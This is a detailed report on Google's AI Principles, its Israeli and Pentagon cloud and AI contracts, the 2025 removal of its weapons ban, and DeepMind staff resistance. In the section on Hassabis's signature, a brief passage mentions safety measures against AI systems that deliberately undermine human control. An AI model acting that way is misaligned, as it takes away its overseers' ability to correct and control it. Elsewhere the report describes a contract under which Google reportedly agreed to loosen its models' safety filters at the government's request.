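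The products that Google declined to sell are better evidence. In 2018 the council supported a proposal not to offer general-purpose facial recognition, although customers had asked for it. Google later sold vetted media companies a tool that recognises only celebrities. It also decided not to release its text-to-speech models openly, because people could use them for deception. Google Cloud turned down many custom projects for judging people's creditworthiness and then paused all such work, because the systems might have treated women and minorities unfairly.

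Google probably lost some business because of these decisions, so the principles were more than publicity. However, none of the six examples in its 2019 and 2020 reports involved a military customer, and the credit cases fell under the objective on unfair bias rather than the list of prohibited uses. These examples are therefore little help in judging how reviewers applied the ban on weapons.

The central team later lost its separate position. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) announced that the team would move into the company's compliance office. In early 2024, the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left the team, and about 90% of its staff moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google told WIRED that the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details, according to an extract published by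 OODA Loop.

### The external advisory council

Google briefly tried to add an outside check. On 26 March 2019 it announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named the members, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April.

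Google dissolved the council on 4 April. Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a letter objecting to its membership, as MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported. Much of the criticism concerned past political comments by Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Employees who had opposed military work also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, according to Neowin's *Google kills off its AI ethics council just a week after formation*. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, had already declined to take part.

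The council could only have given advice, and Google had chosen all its members, so it would have been much weaker than the board DeepMind's founders sought in Project Mario. Still, its members would have learned about some disputed cases. Employee pressure helped produce the principles in 2018, and less than a year later it helped end the council, the only standing group of outsiders that would have discussed how Google applied the principles.

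After that, Google got some of its outside advice from consultants. It hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to assess the celebrity tool and adopted BSR's recommendations. By January 2021, BSR had also given Google advice about Israel that would have cost much more to follow.

### Two Pentagon cloud contracts

Google withdrew from the contest for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, on 8 October 2018. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quoted a spokesperson as saying that Google withdrew because it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI Principles and because parts of the contract required government certifications that it lacked. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* added that Google would have bid for some of the work if the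 Pentagon had been willing to use several suppliers.

The missing certifications had already made Google unlikely to win and might have been enough to keep it out, so it had little to lose by citing its ethics. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) also pointed out that Google withdrew only four days before bids were due. Google had published the principles four months earlier, so they don't explain why it waited so long.

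The ethical reason is more convincing when combined with the complaint about a single supplier, because a sole supplier might have had to host whatever the Pentagon wanted, including software for choosing targets, while one of several suppliers could have left that work to its rivals. Google's Aileen Black said at the time that the company was "heavily pursuing" Pentagon contracts open to several cloud suppliers, according to Edwards (2018).

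In November 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told a conference that leaving Project Maven had been a decision about "a discrete contract". Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) reported that Google was already working for the Pentagon on cybersecurity, health care and business automation, and was seeking certifications to handle classified data. Walker also said that Google was not pursuing weapons work. Fortune's Nolan later wrote that the Maven protest had made Google wary of any defence project, but by Walker's account it was mostly wary of weapons work.

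After abandoning JEDI, the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 to share a new cloud contract worth $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). It covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data. A general quoted in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* (Lopez, 2022) said the contract would support everyone from strategic commanders to soldiers "down in that foxhole".

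The prohibited-uses list was the same in 2022 as in 2018, and it did not stop Google from supplying cloud services for the Pentagon's combat operations. JEDI is therefore only modest evidence that the list restricted the company. The 2022 contract did not in itself break the list, which generally allowed cloud services for armies, although particular uses of those services might have.

### Project Nimbus

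Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. Google knew before it bid that it would have little control. In December 2020 one of its lawyers warned executives that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

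The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal report from January 2021 as predicting "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services. Google could not restrict what the defence ministry moved to its cloud, and customers could use the services for anything legal under the law that applied to them. Google estimated that its Israeli data centre could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other companies.

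These were already "any lawful use" terms in substance. Google accepted them five years before its classified Pentagon contract, while it still promised not to build AI for weapons.

BSR recommended that Google withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google apparently did not follow this advice, since by 2022 the defence ministry had access to Google Cloud's full set of AI tools. Following it would have meant refusing part of what a large customer wanted, whereas BSR's suggestions for the celebrity tool made a product safer to sell.

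Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and its acceptable use policy. But an Israeli government overview of the contract describes "adjusted" terms of service as the only ones that apply, and the finance ministry keeps them confidential. Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy, but according to a second internal report, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favour. According to leaked documents described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the contract also bars Google from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks the terms of service.

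In October 2024 an employee asked Walker how Google ensured Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles. Walker replied that the contract was not designed for classified military work and that everything on the public cloud was subject to Google's usual policies. In effect, he described what customers had promised, although the employee had asked about what Google itself would refuse to do.

Nimbus is very hard to reconcile with Google's 2018 promise to "work to limit" harmful uses, because Google had agreed not to restrict this customer. Whether Nimbus broke the prohibited-uses list is less clear. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that Israel required state-owned weapons makers to buy cloud services from the two companies, but a weapons maker can use such services for work unrelated to weapons, such as payroll.

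Google could have negotiated more control, or declined to bid. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its ban on mass surveillance by cutting off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud services. Microsoft acted only after the Guardian reported the unit's activities, so its monitoring was hardly better than Google's. But it had kept the right to act on what it learned.

### How DeepMind's models reached military customers

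Google Cloud added DeepMind's models to the services it sold, and governments that rented them supplied their own data and instructions, so no DeepMind researcher had to take part. Google employees told TIME that for privacy reasons the company sees little of what governments do on its cloud, which could make it impossible to check whether they obey its ban on violent uses.

Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud for storing data and using AI services. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a March 2024 draft contract under which Google would charge the ministry more than $1 million to help give more military units access. The copy was unsigned, and TIME found no evidence that the ministry used Google's technology to choose targets. But Google's consultants would have helped design the system, a closer involvement than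 renting out servers.

The most specific allegation of a breach concerns a request for technical support. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described a complaint that a former Google employee filed in August 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. According to the complaint, someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google in July 2024 for help making DeepMind's Gemini identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video, and Google's staff suggested solutions and ran internal tests.

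The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The complaint links the work to the war in Gaza but cites no specific evidence.

Google denied breaking its principles. It said it had given standard help-desk answers and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. This defence is weak because the list had no exception for small customers. The spending may not have been trivial either. The Post noted that Google's separate video-analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 more hours of footage each month.

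Google's better defence is that it had promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons, and answering a customer's question about a general model is arguably neither. It is also unclear whether or how the Israeli military used the labels. The incident therefore doesn't prove that Google breached the 2018 list, but the task closely resembled Project Maven.

The whistleblower called the internal ethics reviews "robust" in general but said that "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza. The praise is fairly credible because it comes from an accuser, and it fits the other evidence that reviews worked better on Google's own products than on important government customers. The Post had earlier reported that Google employees rushed to give Israel's military more access to AI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. One of them warned that the defence ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon.

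### The DeepMind letter of May 2024

Some DeepMind researchers learned about these sales from the press. Nearly 200 people, about 5% of the lab's staff, signed a letter to its leaders dated 16 May 2024. The letter linked to TIME's report on the defence ministry, but the signatories stressed that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict.

They demanded that DeepMind's leaders investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to prevent such access in future. The last demand was close to what the founders had hoped to get from the ethics board ten years earlier.

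DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy. She added that she was proud of Google's record on responsible AI.

Her first assurance was about DeepMind's own conduct, but the signatories were worried about how customers used its models. The second addressed customers, but it depended on rules that Google could barely monitor and, in Israel's case, could not enforce by cutting off access. By August Google had met none of the three demands. One person with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the leadership had given "no meaningful response".

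In the passages TIME quoted, the signatories appealed to Google's AI Principles and DeepMind's mission statement, not to the 2014 terms. This may have weakened their case, because the principles allowed much military work and the 2014 terms reportedly allowed none. Perhaps they did not know the exact terms, or no longer thought anyone would honour them.

### Whether the 2014 terms had already lapsed

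Google was very probably no longer keeping to the 2014 terms by mid-2024. TIME reported that it was selling DeepMind technology to armies as part of its cloud software, and named Israel's defence ministry as a customer. Hassabis reportedly described the promise as covering anyone's use of the technology. If it did, those sales broke it, even if the ministry never used the technology for weapons.

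Ibrahim's answer also suggests that there was no binding promise to keep DeepMind's technology away from armies. Such a promise would have been the obvious thing to tell worried staff, but the meeting notes that TIME described don't mention one. She relied instead on the general policies that apply to any Google Cloud customer.

Google may not have broken its promise. The promise may have covered only Google's own military projects, so it could still have been in force without preventing sales to armies. Or DeepMind's leaders may have agreed to drop it, perhaps when the lab merged with Google Brain in 2023. Ending the promise by agreement would be more honourable than breaking it, but the same customers would have got the models.

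It is less clear when the promise stopped working. It appears to have been in danger from 2021, because under Nimbus the Israeli government could use any service in Google's catalogue and Google had given up the right to refuse. From then on, Google could keep the promise for that customer only by leaving DeepMind's technology out of the catalogue, which after the merger would have meant leaving out Gemini.

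## The 2025 removal and the reasons given for it

On 30 January 2025, Google's website still listed four kinds of AI use that the company would not pursue. On 4 February, Google published new AI Principles without that list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the update in an accompanying post but did not mention that it removed a ban on weapons.

Hassabis reportedly obtained a promise from Google in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology away from armies, and in 2018 he pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. By 2025 he ran the unit that built nearly all of Google's large models, and he was better placed than anyone else from DeepMind to defend the list.

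### How the list disappeared

Reporters found the change by comparing versions of the page. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) relied on a copy in the Internet Archive, and *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots. A Google spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance, and referred other reporters to the post.

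On 19 February three US senators complained to Pichai about the omission. In the *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025), published by Senator Markey's office, they asked why Google had dropped the limits and whether it was already developing weapons. They also asked whether it would consult workers and outside experts before starting any work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

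No published account appears to name the people who decided to drop the list, or anyone who argued for keeping it. Google doesn't seem to have consulted DeepMind's staff widely. Tech Edition (2025), relaying a Financial Times report, wrote that many of them thought the removal went against the lab's original mission and that some felt "duped", which people who had taken part in the decision are unlikely to have felt. At least five had resigned, but they were also angry about Google's cloud contract with Israel, so the removal may not have been their main reason. Elsewhere in the company, one employee asked on an internal message board, "Are we the baddies?", according to a Business Insider story that Kastle FM reposted.

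The removal came two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Pichai attended. Fortune noted that Trump had quickly cancelled an order by Joe Biden that required safety practices for AI. Google may have wanted to please the new administration. But the post also introduced Google's sixth annual report on responsible AI, so it would probably have published something about its principles around then anyway.

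Military sales alone don't look like a strong motive. The BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to spend $75 billion on AI projects that year. Google shares the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract with three other companies, and a quarter of it would be $2.25 billion, or 3% of Alphabet's planned AI spending. Hassabis later hinted at a broader commercial reason when he told Perrigo that working with governments also lets Google work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

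### What Hassabis and Manyika argued

Hassabis and Manyika began by describing how AI had changed since 2018, from a niche research topic to a technology that billions of people used and countless organisations built their own products on. They added that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published frameworks for safe AI. Google had based its latest progress report on a framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency. They seem to have meant that a company's own rules matter less once shared standards exist.

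Their argument about security was shorter. They said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". They also said that Google would still respect international law and human rights, and would still ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

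The spread of AI is a good reason to let customers use general models in many ways, but the 2018 list mostly allowed that already, much as a steel company can sell to almost anyone and still refuse to make bombs. Shared standards could replace a ban on weapons only if they also banned weapons, and Hassabis and Manyika did not claim that any of them did.

The remaining argument, about security, could justify dropping the ban. Someone who thinks democracies are in danger may reasonably want Google to help arm them. Hassabis and Manyika did not argue for this, nor did they say what new projects the change was meant to allow.

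### The two interviews

Hassabis defended the change about a week later at an AI summit in Paris. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* quotes him as saying, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He said circumstances had changed because many companies now offered capable models and Western democratic values were under threat. He still thought nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them. He was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to make difficult choices.

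In April he gave Perrigo much the same reasons. He also distinguished "commoditized" technology, which anyone can get, from work Google does specially for a customer. His examples of the special work were cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought Google was the best in the world and had "a moral duty" to help.

If those were the projects Hassabis had in mind, Google could have pursued them without dropping the list, including its ban on weapons. In 2018 it had named cybersecurity among the areas where it would keep working with armed forces, and defending people against a biological attack is neither weapons work nor surveillance.

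A better example for Hassabis would have been software that helps an invaded country find the crews firing missiles at its cities. The 2018 list would have forbidden Google to develop it, however many lives it saved, because its purpose is to help an army attack people. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a thoughtful person could decide that such a rule was wrong. Hassabis gave no such example in either interview.

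His point about availability is also weaker than it first seems. Suppose that an army Google turns away would get an equally good model elsewhere with probability *s*. By supplying the model, Google then adds only a fraction (1 − *s*) of the harm *R* that the army does with it, but also only the same fraction of the benefit *B*. The test that benefits must substantially outweigh harms becomes

*(1 − s)B > k(1 − s)R*,

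which is the same as *B > kR* whenever *s* is below 1. The availability of other models makes Google's decision less important, but it cannot turn a project that fails the test into one that passes. The result would be different if rivals supplied armies with fewer safeguards than Google, since refusing would then lead to more harm. Hassabis didn't make that argument either.

### Objections to case-by-case weighing

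*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) argues that weighing benefits against harms is not a principle, because a principle has to bind people before a tempting case arrives and keep binding them even if the benefits then seem larger than the harms. A company that promises only to decide each case as it arises cannot break that promise.

A football referee could refuse all gifts from clubs, or accept a gift only if its benefits substantially outweigh the risk of bias. Under the second rule, an honest referee may still conclude each time that a watch or a dinner does no harm. Clubs also have a reason to keep offering, because the next gift might be acceptable.

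Google's reviewers face a similar problem. If they wrongly approve a harmful project 5% of the time, and 20 such projects come before them, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64*.

A large customer's money could make mistakes more likely. This can also happen under a ban, since somebody has to decide what counts as a weapon, but that is usually easier to judge than whether a weapon will do more good than harm.

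Hassabis could reasonably reply that a ban rules out good projects along with bad ones, and that the 2018 list was never much of a commitment because Google itself interpreted it and was always free to change it. Although the list could not prevent Google from changing course, it made doing so harder, because dropping the ban drew hostile press coverage and a letter from three senators. Outsiders may never hear about it if Google's reviewers approve a doubtful project under the new test.

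Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) questioned how closely Google had followed the old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. DeepMind staff had cited them in their 2024 letter, without success. Human Rights Watch also argued that the removal showed why voluntary rules cannot replace law. One of its researchers, Anna Bacciarelli, told the BBC that Google's decision was "unilateral".

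Other critics focused on what Google might now build. Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) warned of mass surveillance and of drones that pick their targets partly by computer. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Tracy Pizzo Frey, who spent five years applying the principles at Google Cloud, wrote that "the last bastion is gone", according to VentureBeat's *Google drops AI weapons ban*.

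A Pentagon contest a year later gives some support to both sides. Google entered a $100 million competition to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms and got through the first selection. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quoted, it withdrew on 11 February 2026 after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. So Google can still refuse military work under the new principles. But if the drones were to carry weapons, the old list would have ruled out entering at all.

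Turner also denied that the argument about democracies justified dropping the prohibitions. Even if the West would lose to authoritarian states without autonomous weapons, Turner argued, Google could support the uses it considered ethical and refuse the rest. This is a good reply to the view that Google must choose between helping governments and having limits, but a weaker one to the view that democracies need weapons from Google.

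The columnist Parmy Olson rejected the idea that ethical rules should evolve with the market. She also found it troubling that Hassabis "of all people" had signed the justification, and wrote that his 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons "hasn't counted for much". That last criticism is a little unfair, because the pledge covered only lethal autonomous weapons, and signing a post that omits a broader ban does not break it.

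### Had the principles changed?

Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner compared this with the announcement of their removal, which Hassabis had co-written, and concluded that "both cannot be true". On his last day at the lab, Turner pointed out the discrepancy in a staff discussion channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

Hassabis may have used "principles" to mean the values behind the document, with the list as one application of them to the world of 2018. This charitable reading would reconcile the two statements. He said in the same answer that Google had "updated things recently", so he was not hiding the change from Perrigo.

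Even so, his answer was misleading, because Google had removed the ban on weapons from a document called the AI Principles. A company can describe its principles so broadly that they seem unchanged, but people who knew about the ban would rightly see its removal as a change.

### Four readings of Hassabis's signature

Hassabis may have signed the post for several reasons, and each would lead one to expect different evidence.

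| If Hassabis... | One would expect... |
|---|---|
| changed his mind | reasons based on events since 2018, and new rules that match what he still opposes |
| yielded to Google | signs of an earlier argument, or a half-hearted defence afterwards |
| gave up the pledge for influence elsewhere | a gain on some subject he cared about more |
| had no say and lent his name | a decision by others, and a defence that kept to the official wording |

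**He may have changed his mind**, and his reasons fit this reading fairly well. In both interviews he pointed to new dangers and the spread of capable models, and he told Axios that things were very different from "8 to 10 years ago". Around that time, he told an audience at the British Museum that DeepMind had ruled out military work. His insistence that nothing had changed fits less well, although executives are usually reluctant to admit a reversal.

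Google's new principles have no ban on autonomous weapons, which is harder to explain. Hassabis still opposed such weapons a week after the removal. If he had been free to write the new principles, he could have replaced the broad weapons ban with a narrow one that matched his own pledge. Either he did not ask for one, perhaps because he trusted the review committees, or he asked and was refused.

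Hassabis may have yielded to Google. He had lost to Pichai before, over Project Mario. Perrigo suggested that Google also has strong leverage over him because his life's goal is to build AGI, which takes computing power that only a few companies have. Nobody has reported that Hassabis objected to the removal, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because he tends to campaign in private. His public defence of the removal is slightly stronger evidence against it. He chose to call some government work a moral duty, whereas a reluctant signatory would more likely have repeated the post and changed the subject.

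**He gave up the pledge for influence elsewhere.** He might have wanted the safety measures announced in the same post in return. Google was updating its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models, with new measures against the theft of models and against AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. When Perrigo asked him about the risks of AI, he named similar concerns, misuse by "bad actors" and the difficulty of controlling very capable systems, and did not mention Western armies.

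Mallaby has described similar priorities, telling Goldsmith that in 2023 Hassabis privately suggested international talks on AI safety, including China, to the British prime minister. Mallaby was less impressed by Hassabis's faith in having a say in decisions, which he called a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance".

There is no evidence of a bargain, however. Google had introduced the safety framework in 2024 and had its own reasons to improve it. It seems more likely that Hassabis saved his influence for subjects he thought more important, without trading the weapons ban for anything in particular.

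The least convincing explanation is that Hassabis had no say in the decision and only signed the post. Pichai signed the 2018 principles but not the 2025 post, and Google may have thought a Nobel Prize-winning scientist would make the change look better. Policy staff may well have drafted the text, as they often do for executives. But Hassabis defended the decision in his own words and spoke of what "we" had updated. Even if he had no say over the list, he could have let someone else sign the post.

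The most likely explanation is that Hassabis had partly changed his mind about working with governments and did not think the weapons ban was worth fighting for. That would explain why he defended the change willingly and why the new principles lack even a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. He may still have yielded under pressure, which would be much more believable if an early draft contained such a ban or a colleague described an argument over it.

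### Why the signature is poor evidence about 2018

DeepMind's leaders were probably no longer defending the prohibitions in February 2025, since Hassabis signed the announcement and none of the lab's other leaders appears to have objected in public. Hassabis might have defended the prohibitions until shortly before then and lost, but he would have had little reason to sign if he was still resisting. Any credit DeepMind deserves for keeping the list in force must therefore be for what it did in earlier years.

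His signature is much weaker evidence about who brought about or wrote the 2018 list. People often abandon rules they once wanted, as well as rules that others wrote. Pichai published the 2018 principles under his own name and was still chief executive when Google removed the prohibitions, but the removal doesn't prove that he had no part in creating them.

Someone who had fought for the list might have been slightly less willing to sign its removal. Suppose that Hassabis would have signed with probability 0.6 if DeepMind had helped to shape the 2018 list, and 0.7 if it had not. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should then lower the probability that DeepMind helped from 50% to about 46%. (These figures are invented, but any pair as close together would make little difference.)

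## The 2026 Pentagon contract and the response inside DeepMind

After Google removed its list of prohibited uses, no published rule stopped it from selling AI for weapons. It could still turn down a project after an internal review, write limits into a contract, or give way to its employees, as it had in 2018. In late April 2026, it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", although hundreds of employees had asked it not to. About eleven weeks earlier, however, it had left a Pentagon drone contest after an ethics review.

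### What Google agreed to

Google and the Pentagon agreed that the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate" human oversight. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quoted this clause and another that gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

The first clause looks like a ban, but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon, whereas "shall not" would. Common Dreams, a progressive news site relaying a Reuters report, described the clause more or less as a ban.

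Even if the contract's restrictions were binding, they would not protect people outside the United States from mass surveillance, because they mention only domestic surveillance. They would also allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, and presumably the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Google also promises "appropriate human oversight" in its 2025 principles, so it can fairly easily argue that the contract complies with them.

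The word "lawful" does not necessarily exclude mass surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may legally buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which can amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

Google had already given up control over a customer in its Nimbus contract with Israel. In the Pentagon contract, it also agreed to help adjust its models' safety settings and filters at the government's request. Bullock took this to mean Google must remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker". Both had incomplete information, and Bullock warned that other parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances.

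According to Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned over the contract, managers reassured staff that Google was only providing API access to its commercial models. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the supplier can normally inspect those requests. Turner guessed that Google would instead put servers inside the Pentagon's closed network, with no link back to the company, reasoning that no commander would send secret plans to Google. He also noted that secret work requires isolation from commercial cloud systems. If he is right, Google will probably never learn how the Pentagon uses its models unless the Pentagon tells it.

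### How Google defended the deal

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. The agreements were with Google and six other companies, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). According to a news report that Turner quoted, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic, which had refused such terms.

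Google relied heavily on other companies having agreed as well. A spokesperson said the company was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, and a memo to staff said Google "proudly" works with the military. On the day Google signed, Kent Walker wrote in a routine staff newsletter that the company supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field" on lawful use, but he did not mention the contract.

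That consensus was recent. OpenAI had announced its deal only at the end of February, on the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. Turner also cited a Pentagon memo of 9 January that gave all AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms. When companies sign one after another under a deadline, their agreement is poor evidence that they think the terms are wise.

The risks of refusing gave Google a better argument. The Pentagon had just ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google does far more business with the government than Anthropic did. The contract's value can hardly have mattered. Common Dreams put it at $200 million, which Google's parent, Alphabet, takes in about every four hours, based on the recent quarterly revenue of $109.9 billion cited in TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*. If money was a motive,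 Google was probably thinking of later contracts, or of what a hostile government could cost it.

### The petition and the court brief

Much of what outsiders know about the resistance comes from Turner, who organised a large part of it. He did not quote private conversations without permission, and he told readers to take into account that they could not check his descriptions. Press reports support the existence of the petition, the brief and the April letter.

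On 25 February, Turner read that the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum. The next day he wrote in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He approached them privately about a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. The usual figure of about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google Research comes only from Turner. Transformer reported "over 100", perhaps from an earlier count.

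The petitioners asked Dean to stop any deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper limits. The New York Times reported that many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere but left this out of the petition to improve their chances. Turner later regretted the omission.

Dean was a sensible choice. He had signed the autonomous weapons pledge as an individual, and in February he tweeted that mass surveillance violates the US constitution. Turner also thought that Pichai would shrug off a hundred ordinary resignations but might listen to one person he could not replace. He preferred not to depend on a group, because managers could split it by offering a few members large bonuses to stay. Suppose a joint threat to resign works only if all ten people hold firm, and each does so with probability 0.9. The threat then survives with probability

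*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35*.

A single person holds firm with probability 0.9 on the same assumption, but the plan fails completely if that person never makes the threat.

In March Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. In the brief, AI experts from competing companies told the court that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Turner said he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind. He also wrote to Google's lawyers suggesting that the company file its own brief. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

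The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon. On 18 March The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quoted, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 Maven protest. The signatures added to their concern that Google might back out of a deal after agreeing to it. The protest was still affecting Google's military business eight years later. However, the evidence comes from a few unnamed people, and their doubts did not prevent the contract. The doubts may even have weakened Google's bargaining position, since a supplier that officials suspect of disloyalty has more reason to accept every term.

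### Turner's counter-proposal

Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of "all lawful use" terms. He has since published a generic version, so anyone can check its contents. Its two main rules were these:

- Google's AI would not help to select and attack targets without human control over each attack. A neutral auditor would check this. Missile defence and logistics would remain allowed.
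- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation.

If a customer insisted on "all lawful use" wording, Google would demand to see the legal memos behind the intended uses and decline any use that broke its rules.

The chief scientist would appoint a board of seven senior staff to review military contracts. Google Cloud would get two of the seats, and a review could delay a deal by at most ten days. The board could only advise, but a yearly report to Google's AI employees would disclose every time the company overruled it. Google would also have to give notice before dissolving the board. Turner wanted to make sure that nobody could weaken it as quietly as the 2018 principles had been weakened.

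His account is the only source for what happened to the proposal. At a lunch on 17 March he suggested that Dean lead the board, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them passed him to subordinates, who seemed excited but said he would not hear back for months. He pressed the senior staff for a decision, and they did not answer. Google signed the Pentagon contract later in April.

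Hassabis replied and sent the proposal to the people who would normally judge it. Turner saw no sign that he also pushed them for an answer. Senior managers had meanwhile kept telling Turner that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer the same thing, but that researcher may have been Turner.

The proposal probably could not have produced a better contract. Turner accepted that the Pentagon would have refused such limits, and said that Google could then have walked away. In practice, he was asking Google to give up the deal. The board would also have depended on a chief scientist who cared about the subject, and Dean announced in August that he was leaving. Google would then have chosen the person who appointed future board members.

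### From the April letter to the union campaign

On 27 April more than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that only this would rule out harmful uses happening without their knowledge. Turner signed, though he thought a ban on all classified work drew the line in the wrong place. Google signed the contract the same day.

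A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures and that many colleagues still did not know the contract existed.

On 5 May staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of the CWU's members at the lab had backed the request. DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted, and the percentage does not show how many CWU members the lab had.

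The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its 2018 commitments on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for a right to refuse work on moral grounds and an independent ethics body, much as DeepMind's founders had in 2014. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traced the campaign to Google dropping the pledges in 2025. Employees could therefore still base a specific demand on the list of prohibited uses more than a year after Google deleted it.

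Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. If talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can compel an employer to recognise a union (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that an election among 1,200 London employees was coming soon, but the staff had still not voted by 1 December. A recent change in the law makes it easier for a union to win. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a union now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, and no longer needs the support of 40% of the workers it would represent. If 600 of the 1,200 vote, the union would need 301 votes instead of the 480 required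 under the old rule.

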